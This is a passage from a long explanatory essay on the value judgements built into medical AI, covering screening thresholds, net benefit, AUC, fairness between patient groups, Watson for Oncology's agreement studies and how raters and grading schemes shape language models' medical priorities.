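Setting a minimum sensitivity also hides how many false alarms are accepted for each extra cancer found. A programme that must find at least 90% of cancers has to choose setting B, whether that adds 600 false alarms or 6,000. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for such rules in decision theory, because the threshold needed to reach 90% depends on the model and on how common the disease is.

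#### The area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. Settings A and B lie on the same curve and share one AUC, so a service cannot use the AUC to choose between them.

The AUC also doesn't settle whether to use the model at all. A model that offered both settings would normally have a high AUC, above 0.9, yet someone who would accept only five false alarms per cancer should reject both settings. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the test of 894 women. At the 10% threshold it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman the extensive operation would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model's advantage is worth only about 14 extra true positives per 1,000 women, which can't be worked out from the AUC.

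The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it also stays the same when the probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the new numbers would advise even the women at highest risk against extensive surgery.

The AUC also has hidden exchange rates between missed cancers and false alarms. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain a result that David Hand published in 2009. For a calibrated model, the AUC averages the model's performance over many thresholds, weighted by how often the model gives each score. If most women score below 1%, most of the weight goes to thresholds below 1%. Researchers who compare two models by AUC may therefore be judging them by two different sets of exchange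 rates that nobody chose. Flores and colleagues think the AUC does suit one situation, when a clinic has a fixed number of places to fill but the developers don't yet know how many.

#### Weights in training

Developers can also build the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms into the loss function by weighting the errors. If each missed cancer counts w times as much as a false alarm, a cut-off of 50% on the weighted score corresponds to a cut-off of 1/(1 + w) on the true risk. For w = 99, the cut-off on the true risk is 1%.

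Developers often weight the two classes so that the few women with cancer count as much in total as the many without it. In the example, this means w = 166, the same rate as in Youden's index. Anyone who then applies a 50% cut-off has accepted 166 false alarms per cancer, though the developer may see the weighting as a technical fix for unbalanced data. Users can also apply a value judgement twice. If developers trained a model with w = 10, and a hospital that didn't know this set a threshold of 2% on the weighted score, it would recall women with a true risk of only 0.2%. The hospital would be accepting 490 false alarms per cancer while believing the figure was 49.

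Losses without explicit weights still weigh missed cancers against false alarms when researchers use them to grade finished models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer). Flores and colleagues show that this score gives equal weight to all thresholds from 0 to 100%. Half of that weight therefore falls on thresholds above 50%, which imply that a false alarm is worse than a missed cancer. Log loss, the other common choice, puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 100%.

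The weighting of errors would not affect the choice between a perfect model and its rivals, because the true probabilities do best at every threshold. When all the models are imperfect, the weighting can change which one does best. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer risk, focusing on thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, where guidelines disagree about when to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. One model was trained with a built-in threshold of 2%. It had the worst Brier score and log loss overall, and its AUC was 0.59, against 0.61 for the best model. Between those thresholds, though, its weighted error was about a fifth lower than that of any other model. A hospital that chose by the usual measures would have rejected the most useful model for this decision, though none of the four was good at ranking women by risk.

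### Current guidance and common practice

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They checked whether each measure is "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than the right ones. Accuracy fails this test at a threshold of 2%, because someone who knew every woman's true risk and recalled those above 2% would get a lower accuracy than someone who recalled nobody. They also checked whether each measure either describes statistical performance or evaluates decisions using explicit weights for each kind of error, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures pass both tests, 14 pass one, and only the F1 score fails both.

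When researchers corrected ADNEX's underestimated risks, all the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy, F1 and most similar summaries got noticeably worse. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have undone the correction.

The published version of the review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), came out in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It recommends that every study report four things:

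- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with what happened
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the disease

Researchers may add sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures. The reviewers still include the AUC because it shows how well a model separates sick people from healthy ones, which helps developers see what to improve. They object only to treating the AUC as evidence that a model is useful.

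*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) covers medical image analysis, including programs that outline tumours or count cells. Its consortium of 73 experts held five workshops and ran nine surveys, and accepted a recommendation only if more than 75% agreed. Users first describe the medical problem, including whether some errors are worse than others, and a decision tree then leads them to suitable measures. If errors differ in severity, the experts generally recommend expected cost, which multiplies each kind of error by a stated penalty and adds up the results, but they also list net benefit as an option. They insist that the medical problem should determine the measure, which can then guide the choice of training loss, whereas developers often grade a model with whatever formula they used to train it.

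The two sets of guidance conflict in places, even though five researchers worked on both. *Metrics Reloaded* allows the F1 family for some classification tasks, while Van Calster and colleagues warn against F1 for models that support medical decisions. For the decision to recall a woman, the warning seems right, because F1 does not reflect how many healthy women a model correctly leaves alone. That objection does not apply to software that marks spots on a scan, because nobody can count the places where it correctly marked nothing. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about such tasks.

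Practice lags well behind either document. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. More than half of the relevant papers at two of the conferences reported accuracy. At the third, which specialises in health, the AUC was the most common measure. Fewer than 15% used a proper score such as the Brier score. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) still describes academic medical AI as typically optimising accuracy, sensitivity and the AUC on curated datasets.

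### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit makes the exchange rate visible, which is an advantage over the alternatives. Its most basic weakness is that it puts every harm on one scale. A false alarm that ends after one extra X-ray counts the same as one that ends in an infected biopsy wound. Every cancer found also counts as a full benefit, even an overdiagnosed one. If two of the six extra cancers in setting B were overdiagnosed and each counted as another false alarm, the number of false alarms per useful detection would rise from 99 to about 150. Counting unnecessary surgery as a greater harm than a false alarm would raise it further.

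Analysts can reduce this problem by counting different harms separately. Vickers and colleagues describe an adjustment for burdensome tests. If doctors would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one cancer, even if the scans were perfectly accurate, the analyst subtracts 1/30 from the net benefit of any model that requires a scan. Similar adjustments could cover overdiagnosis, but someone would have to estimate how common and how harmful it is. The benefit of finding a cancer also depends on what doctors do next, and analysts usually assume that benefit without measuring it.

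The exchange rate between missed cancers and false alarms is also subjective. Vickers and colleagues answer that analysts can vary it and see whether the conclusion changes. This works well when one option is better across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, but their own example shows how it can fail. In 100 men with raised PSA, 25 have high-grade prostate cancer. Using a new blood marker to decide whom to biopsy would cut the number of biopsies from 100 to 72 but miss three of the cancers. If doctors accept at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, biopsying every man has a slightly higher net benefit than using the marker (16.7% against 16.4%). If they accept at most nine, the marker has the higher net benefit, and no urologist could credibly claim to know which limit is right.

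People also choose the range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist who settles on 5% to 20% for prostate biopsies. The urologist sets the lower end by reasoning that about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and that a man's risk of high-grade cancer should be higher than his risk of infection. That comparison makes sense only if an infection is about as bad as a delayed diagnosis, which is a debatable value judgement. The 2008 paper used 10% to 40%, but for any prostate cancer rather than only high-grade disease. A lower range is reasonable for more dangerous cancers, so a decision about what counts as cancer also affects which thresholds look sensible.

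Vickers and colleagues don't think patients need to be directly involved in setting the range of thresholds for a study, since a doctor can allow for those who dislike medical procedures. But the doctor then has to guess what patients want, when researchers could ask them. Flores and colleagues object that net benefit gives every true positive the same value, even though a man who dreads the side effects of prostate treatment gains less from a correct diagnosis than a man who doesn't mind them. It is therefore safe to compare two models at the same threshold, but an average of net benefit across thresholds that represent different patients has no clear meaning.

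Net benefit is a total, so it doesn't show who is harmed. The six women whose cancers only setting B would find are different people from the 596 who would get the extra false alarms, and adding up their gains and losses assumes that a large benefit to a few can make up for small harms to many. Most people accept this trade-off in screening, within limits. But setting A's net benefit at a 2% threshold would be 39.9 whether its 398 false alarms were spread evenly across all the women or fell mostly on one group, such as women with dense breasts.

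## Which patients bear the errors

Like net benefit, the usual method of training a model does not account for which patients bear the errors. It minimises the average error, so each group of patients counts in proportion to its size.

In an invented example, a training set has 9,500 women from group A and 500 from group B. One adjustment to the model would lower the error rate by 1 percentage point in group A and raise it by 10 points in group B. That means 95 fewer errors in group A and 50 more in group B, so the overall error rate falls and the software makes the adjustment. A more flexible model might avoid the trade-off by learning a separate pattern for each group, but it would still have only 500 women to learn group B's pattern from.

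Developers can collect more images from the smaller group or give its errors more weight. The software would reject the adjustment if each error in group B counted more than 1.9 times as much as an error in group A. A weight of 19 would give the two groups equal total weight. The data can't show whether the right weight is 1, 2 or 19, because the weight expresses how many extra errors in group A are worth accepting to prevent one in group B. Collecting more images is less contentious because nobody has to lose accuracy, but somebody still has to decide how much to spend on it and whether patients should wait.

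### Two standards of fairness

One common standard of fairness is calibration within groups, where a given score means the same risk in every group. Another is an equal miss rate, where the model misses the same share in every group of the people who have the disease. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, define both mathematically and note that conflicting standards generally can't all be met at once.

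Suppose a model gives every woman a score of either 6% or 0.2%, and a screening service recalls those who score 6%. The scores are exactly right in both groups of 10,000 women.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Women scoring 6% (recalled) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Women scoring 0.2% (not recalled) | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Cancers found | 60 | 30 |
| Cancers missed | 18 | 19 |
| Miss rate | 23% | 39% |
| False alarms | 940 | 470 |

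Cancer is less common in group B, and a larger share of that group's cancers occurs in women with low scores, so the model meets the first standard but fails the second.

The service could equalise the miss rates by recalling about 3,850 of the low-scoring women in group B. That would find roughly 8 more cancers, but the share of healthy women in group B who get a false alarm would rise from 5% to 43%. The service would not recall women in group A with the same 0.2% risk. It could instead stop recalling about 200 of the high-scoring women in group A, but that would miss 12 more cancers without helping anyone in group B.

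A better model could narrow the gap, and a perfect one would close it. With an imperfect model, some inequality will remain, because the error rates are linked. If r is the share of a group that has the disease, and precision is the share of recalled women who have it, then

false-alarm rate = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × r/(1 − r)

Even if two groups had the same precision and the same miss rate, different values of r would give them different false-alarm rates.

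Simple rules have the same problem. Some American insurance covers extra scans for women with extremely dense breasts or a high lifetime risk of breast cancer. In *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density After State-Level Insurance Expansion*, Mahmoud, Ehsan and colleagues (2025) studied 68,478 Black and white women and found that Black women were less likely than white women to meet these criteria, even among women whose mammograms had missed a cancer.

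Calibration within groups treats people with the same risk alike. A doctor advising one patient would favour it, because a score of 6% means a 6% risk in either group. So would a health economist, because applying one threshold to calibrated scores does the most good in total. But calibration alone offers weak protection. If every woman in group B were given the group's average score of 0.49%, the scores would still be calibrated, but a service with a 2% threshold would miss all 49 of the group's cancers.

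An equal miss rate gives everyone who has cancer the same chance of having it found. Patient groups whose cancers doctors have often overlooked have good reason to want this, as does a regulator checking whether a model misses more cancers in some groups than in others. But healthy people in the group with the lower disease rate get more false alarms. The standard also relies on recorded diagnoses, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that fairness measures can mislead when the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in, as cost was for health needs in the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

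For recall decisions, it seems better to start with calibration and use miss rates as a check. A high miss rate in one group justifies looking for a better model or a different test for that group, but it is a poor reason to recall women whose risk is 0.2%.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model's net benefit in each group. At a 2% threshold, the model in the example has a net benefit of 40.8 cancers per 10,000 women in group A and 20.4 in group B. The extra recalls would lower group B's net benefit to about −50, which is worse than recalling nobody. Withholding recalls from group A would lower its net benefit to about 32.5 and leave group B's unchanged. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues share the concern that current fairness methods enforce strict equality, which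 in this example can hurt the people it is meant to help. Equal net benefit would also be a poor goal, since group B has fewer cancers to find.

Pfohl and colleagues tested a way of building equality into training, which penalises a model when its scores follow different patterns in different groups of patients. They tried penalties of various sizes on 25 combinations of database, medical outcome and patient characteristic. In nearly every case, several measures of performance got worse within the groups. The developer also has to choose the size of the penalty, which is another value judgement.

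### Delay, release to everyone or release to some

Sometimes a model works badly for one group and nobody can fix it soon. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) describes three options. Developers can delay the model until it works for everyone, release it to everyone because it works for most people ("expedited deployment"), or release it only to the groups for whom it works ("selective deployment").

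A University of Cambridge model predicts how patients with breast cancer will do under different treatments. It was built with data from almost a million women and no men. Only about one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women, and clinical trials include hardly any men. Differences in hormones and symptoms make it risky to apply women's results to men. Men also need help, since those with breast cancer are 35% more likely to die of it than women with the disease.

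Vandersluis and Savulescu think the researchers were right to release the model for women only. Women needed it urgently, and leaving men out made no man worse off. Including men with so little data on them could have led to bad treatment advice for them and might have made the model less accurate for women. Delaying the model for everyone would have been "levelling down", making one group worse off for the sake of equality without making anyone better off. Their argument is convincing, at least while men get the same care as before.

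The second case is DermAssist, a Google smartphone app for skin conditions, including melanoma. Google released it in Europe in 2021 for people of all skin tones. Of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model, 46 came from people with the darkest of the six standard skin types, as did one of the 4,146 validation samples. Those few samples had to cover 26 conditions, so many conditions had none. Google has said that it gathered more data before the launch, but it has not published results from real use. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask, hypothetically, who should get the app if it helped people with light skin and harmed people with dark skin.

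Melanoma in dark skin resembles male breast cancer in some ways. In the United States, about one patient has dark skin for every 30 with light skin, diagnosis tends to come later, and the disease can look different. But people with dark skin have also suffered injustice in medicine, which may partly explain why the data are missing. Google could also afford to collect more data than a university team, though Vandersluis and Savulescu assume for the sake of argument that money alone would not solve the problem quickly.

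They reject releasing a harmful app to everyone, because that would sacrifice dark-skinned patients for the benefit of others. They also deny that releasing it only for light-skinned patients would be like turning dark-skinned people away from an emergency room. A hospital can admit those people by changing its policy, but nobody can build an accurate model without the necessary knowledge. They admit that this distinction is not sharp, since the knowledge may be missing only because nobody tried hard enough to get it.

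To choose between the remaining options, delay and selective release, they rely on the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, which gives extra but limited weight to benefits for people who are worse off. A large enough benefit to light-skinned patients could therefore justify releasing the app to them first. Developers would have to explain the exclusion openly and gather the missing data urgently, and health services would have to make it easier for the excluded patients to see a specialist.

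Vandersluis and Savulescu's answer also depends on which errors the app makes. If its errors for dark-skinned users were mostly false alarms, and these sent more people to specialists who then caught melanomas, the app might do more good than harm. In that case, they would release it to everyone and publish its sensitivity and specificity for each group. They would exclude dark-skinned users only if the app harmed them overall, for example by wrongly reassuring people with melanoma.

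The argument's weakest assumption is that care for excluded patients stays the same. In *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025) warns that human expertise may decline once algorithms handle most cases, while small excluded groups, such as people with rare diseases, still depend on it. A dermatologist who rarely has to judge a mole without software may get worse at judging the ones the software cannot assess. The excluded patients would then be worse off than if nobody had released the model.

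Companies may also lose interest in the excluded group. With 30 light-skinned patients for each dark-skinned one, an app for light skin alone would cover about 97% of melanoma patients. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge the risk and want regulators to check that a staged release has a good scientific reason and that the developer extends the model on time. These checks seem essential, and they would be more credible if permission for the partial release expired when the developer missed its deadline.

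Selective release also requires reliably telling which group a patient belongs to. This is easy enough for most men and women, but skin tone varies continuously, and trans women and very young women with breast cancer may also be poorly represented in the data. Software that detects unfamiliar cases might help, but researchers have questioned its reliability. Where nobody can separate the groups, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying release.

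### Recent evidence from breast screening

Breast density is the clearest source of unequal results, and the problem long predates AI. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* reports that mammography finds about 85% of cancers in fatty breasts and 51% to 71% in extremely dense ones. Women in the densest category have the highest risk but make up only 8% to 10% of those screened, so a model fitted to the average gives them little weight.

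One AI system detected cancers best in dense breasts, while another raised more false alarms in them. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, published in 2025, covers 306,839 British mammograms. The AI flagged 41.2% of the interval cancers, ranging from 33.3% to 46.8% across subgroups, and did best in dense breasts. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, also from 2025, reports that a different model was 1.9 times as likely to raise a false alarm in the second-densest category of breast and 2.5 times as likely in the densest.

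The evidence on race and age is mixed. *Age, Race Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Reading by AI* describes an American study from 2024 in which Black women were 1.5 times as likely as white women to get a false positive, and women aged 61 to 70 were 3.5 times as likely as those aged 51 to 60. In the 2025 subgroup study, race and age no longer predicted false positives once the researchers allowed for other factors, such as features of the images. Those factors help to explain the difference between groups, but women recalled because of them are still recalled unnecessarily.

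In Britain, Kelly and colleagues compared Google's system with the first human reader and found no systematic disadvantage by age, ethnicity, breast density or deprivation. The system did particularly well for women over 65. It somewhat overestimated risk in Asian women and in women aged 50 to 59, mostly at scores above the study's thresholds.

The largest recent American study is by Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*. Seven of its nine authors work for DeepHealth, which makes the software. They compared 370,692 exams from before its introduction with 208,891 from afterwards. With the software, a specialist also took a second look at suspicious exams that the first radiologist had not recalled. The number of cancers found rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 exams, and the relative increase was between 20% and 23% in every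 racial and density group. The recall figures look less even:

| Group | Extra cancers found per 1,000 exams | Extra recalls per 1,000 exams | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 1.23 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Black women | 0.91 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Hispanic women | 0.73 | 9.9 | 14 |
| Women with non-dense breasts | 0.88 | 5.0 | 6 |
| Women with dense breasts | 1.14 | 8.9 | 8 |

Hispanic women had more than three times as many extra recalls for each extra cancer found as white women. The gap could be due to chance, because Louis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the software's effect by race or density after adjusting for other factors. Still, "equitable" overstates what these figures show. The study also can't show whether miss rates were equal across groups, because it counted only the cancers that were found.

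### Too few cancers and too few reports

Even very large studies contain few cancers in each subgroup. The study by Kelly and colleagues included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the first reader's, but the uncertainty ranged from 10 points lower to 24 points higher, so the result did not meet the study's criterion for showing that the AI was no worse than the reader. In the companion study by Warren and colleagues, 25 of the 29 patient and equipment subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Studies that report no disparity are therefore often too small to detect a moderate one.

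Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the detection rate in their own data, even 150 cancers would take nearly 20,000. Reaching that number for small ethnic groups means pooling records from many screening services, and those records are often incomplete. Ethnicity was missing for about 8% of the women in Warren and colleagues' study. Of these women, 83 had cancer, and sensitivity among them was 6 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers, though this too could be chance.

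Many studies don't report results by patient group. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* (Smiley, Reategui-Rivera and colleagues, 2025) reviews all nine studies of AI for cancer diagnosis that its search found in one leading journal. Five gave performance figures for subgroups defined by age, gender, type of cancer or other illnesses, but none did so by race or ethnicity. Nine studies from one journal can't establish a rate for the whole field, but the journal belongs to the American Society of Clinical Oncology, whose principles for AI include fairness.

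Few openly available mammography datasets record race and ethnicity, according to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, so outside researchers can't easily check whether error rates differ between these groups. Skin cancer apps can have too few validation images to begin with, since a single image from the darkest skin type can't yield a meaningful error rate.

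## Whose judgement treatment advice systems learn

Researchers can eventually check a screening model against biopsies and follow-up. Treatment advice is harder to check, because a patient who has surgery never finds out how she would have done without it. Developers have therefore trained treatment advice systems largely on what people recommend, so the systems learn those people's priorities along with their knowledge.

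### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and hospitals began using it commercially in 2015. The program took details such as age, cancer stage and test results from a patient's record for the doctor to confirm. It then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). According to *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020), it had access to more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks, but its analysis relied on training by the New York doctors. They also picked some of the papers it cited to support each treatment.

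Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without signs of the disease. A patient who would give up some of that time to avoid nerve damage might rank them differently, and this possibility led to a dispute about patient autonomy. Watson also listed side effects and left some drugs out of its recommendations because of them, but it still ranked treatments by disease-free survival. Di Nucci and colleagues argue that when a company picks one such measure, it turns a contested choice into the default, and that companies are tempted to pick whatever is easiest to count.

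Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that training Watson on seven types of cancer took nearly six years. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, described updating the system as a struggle. A single conference presentation had changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, but Watson needed new literature and new cases before its advice could change.

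In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that criticised this training. According to the AI Incident Database, one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients, so the advice reflected those doctors' own preferences. The documents also described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In a statement carried by Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the recommendations came from system testing and never reached real patients, and that training had originally used real patients' data. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was neither accurate nor timely. It said that Watson by then covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products.

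The small number of doctors who trained Watson seems a more serious problem than the invented patients, which attracted much of the criticism. Real patients' records also contain doctors' choices of treatment, so training on them would still have taught Watson what New York doctors prefer. But the records would have covered the choices of many more doctors, and could have shown what happened to their patients. When only one or two doctors train the system, a personal habit can become a rule for hospitals on other continents. For example, Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin for colorectal cancer patients over 70, because the drug can damage nerves. That may be sound advice, but IBM kept the scoring method confidential, so a hospital could not tell how much of the ranking came from evidence and how much from one doctor's caution.

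In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and products to the investment firm Francisco Partners. AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* lists imaging software and research databases among the products, but not Watson for Oncology. Francisco Partners completed the deal that summer and named the new company Merative (Imaging Technology News, 2022). A consultant quoted by TechTarget said the business never recovered from setbacks caused by early missteps, especially in cancer care.

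### What agreement with local doctors shows

Hospitals mostly tested Watson by comparing its advice with that of a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to decide on treatment. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reports such a comparison at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. One South Korean hospital produced both *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), which covers advanced stomach cancer. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pools nine studies from India, South Korea and China.

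| Study | Patients | Board's choice was green | Board's choice was green or amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues, breast | 638 | not given | 93% |
| Kim and colleagues, colorectal | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Choi and colleagues, stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, pooled | 2,463 for green; 1,807 for green or amber | 52.7% | 81.5% |

Agreement was also high in Thailand (83% across several cancers) and in Shanghai, where *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% across 250 patients.

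The last two columns of the table give very different impressions of the same program. Counting amber as agreement is generous, because a program that marks many treatments amber will rarely disagree with anyone. If Watson marked one of five treatments green, two amber and two red, a board that chose at random would "agree" with it 60% of the time. Even on that count, Zhou and colleagues found that, in the seven studies with full details, the board chose a treatment Watson had marked red for nearly 10% of patients and one Watson did not offer for another 6%. A Dutch protocol, *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, rejects simple counts of agreement and scores treatment advice on a scale from −2 to +2.

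The Indian figure of 93% has another weakness. The board's original decisions dated from 2014 to 2016, so the researchers asked it to reconsider the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without showing it Watson's advice. This was reasonable because new treatments had appeared since then, but reconsidering only the disagreements could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* mentions a separate retrospective analysis in which agreement was 73%. Several of the study's authors worked for IBM.

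The South Korean studies are more informative because they examined why Watson and the board differed. In colorectal cancer, the board's choices followed the main American guideline for 97.1% of patients and Watson's green recommendations followed it for 88.4%, yet their first choices matched for fewer than half of patients. The guideline allows several treatments for many patients, so both could follow it and still disagree. Kim and colleagues think Watson ranked these treatments differently from the board because it was trained on cases from a New York hospital.

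Choi and colleagues sorted the 38 stomach cancer patients for whom the board had not chosen a green treatment:

- For 19 patients who had had their tumours removed, the board chose S-1, a drug that is routine in South Korea but not in the United States. Watson wanted chemotherapy with radiation, or a combination of two other drugs.
- For 11 patients with metastatic cancer of a particular genetic type, the two chose different drug combinations.
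- Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial.
- Three refused an expensive drug that their insurance did not cover.
- For two, Watson had not taken account of the patient's medical history, such as an earlier good response to a drug.

Only the last two look like plain mistakes by the program. The other 36 disagreements came from local practice, money or the patient's wishes, so a higher agreement rate would not necessarily have meant better advice. Doctors in other countries disagreed for similar reasons. In Thailand, they sometimes preferred guidelines from outside the United States, and in China the main reason was cost, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*.

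Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish two reasons for handing a task to a machine: it does the task better, or it saves experts' time. Agreement with a board can support the second reason but not the first. If Watson agrees with a board on the treatment of 90% of patients, it can improve treatment for at most the other 10%, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether Watson or the board was right about them. To find out, researchers would need to compare patients' outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial. Di Nucci and colleagues suggest a weaker test, which is how often experts change their minds after reading the evidence that the program cites. This would be useful to know, but experts might also wrongly defer to the program because its advice is presented confidently.

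Somashekhar and colleagues recommend Watson especially for hospitals with few breast cancer specialists. Those hospitals have the most to gain from good advice but are the least able to recognise when the advice is wrong. A high agreement rate at a well-staffed hospital in Bengaluru gives them some reassurance that Watson's advice is not eccentric, but it doesn't show whether New York's priorities suit their patients.

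### How human judgement enters a language model

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in words, now give medical advice too. Many more people shape a language model than shaped Watson, but they are harder to identify. Yu and colleagues describe the main stages at which this happens.

Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. They choose the collection and remove material they consider inappropriate. If people writing about DCIS have mostly assumed that doctors will operate, the model's answers will tend to reflect that assumption.

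Next, hired workers write example answers for the model to imitate. Other workers rank the model's answers. Software learns to predict these rankings, and developers train the model to give answers that would rank highly. A small group can have a large effect. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. OpenAI recruited them through crowdsourcing websites and screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

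Training on rankings can also erase disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer that advises surgery and 30% prefer one that advises monitoring. If the usual form of this training runs to its end point, it multiplies the odds of the more popular answer by

(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

where β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up advising surgery more than 99.9% of the time. The raters were divided, but a patient who consulted the model would see no sign of it.

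Doctors have a more direct influence when they write grading schemes. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations and gave each criterion points according to how important they judged it. A doctor might award five points for recommending a prompt biopsy and two for asking what the patient wants. A developer who used those scores in training would pass that weighting on to the model.

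Finally, whoever deploys the model can give it instructions that patients may never see. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with growth hormone, which doctors prescribe to some very short children. Treatment is uncontroversial for an eight-year-old boy with a clear deficiency and a mutation that explains it. Their difficult case is a 14-year-old who has always been shorter than about 90% of boys his age, with no known cause. His hormone level peaks at 8 when tested. American doctors consider anything above 10 normal, while many other countries set the cutoff at 7, so even his diagnosis depends on where he lives.

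Two years of daily injections might add 2 centimetres to a boy's height, or nothing, and they carry a small risk of side effects. The boy might think that worthwhile, his doctor might not, and the insurer and the drug company have their own interests. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the same facts three times, telling it to act first as the treating physician, then the insurance company, then the boy's parents. Its answers reflected each role's point of view.

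This flexibility is useful if the user knows about it. A doctor could ask for the insurer's likely objections before writing a letter on the boy's behalf. But an insurer could also offer families a friendly AI medical adviser instructed to favour cheaper care, and its advice might look just like a doctor's. Without such instructions, the model will still give a default recommendation shaped by its training text and its raters, so it is not neutral.

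### An audit of twelve language models

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues set out to measure these defaults in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, posted in May 2026. They later added five doctors to the original 20 and retitled the study *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*

The study uses 50 dilemmas, each with two options that a reasonable doctor could defend. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that it has become disproportionate. The doctor must either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable.

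GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the medical ethics literature. Doctors reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the answer depended on medical evidence rather than values. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept.

The researchers then labelled each option by its effect on four values common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). An option scores +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Every option has some ethical drawback, so none does well on all four values.

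In January 2026, twelve models answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician. Twenty-five American doctors, from fields including oncology and palliative care, answered each case once. Neither the models nor the doctors saw the labels.

To estimate priorities, Chandak and colleagues looked for the weights that best explained each set of choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

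Here Δ is option 1's score on a value minus option 2's, and w is the weight the decision-maker seems to give that value. The four weights were then converted into shares that add up to 100%.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 doctors, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
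| Mistral Large | 22.1% | 32.7% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
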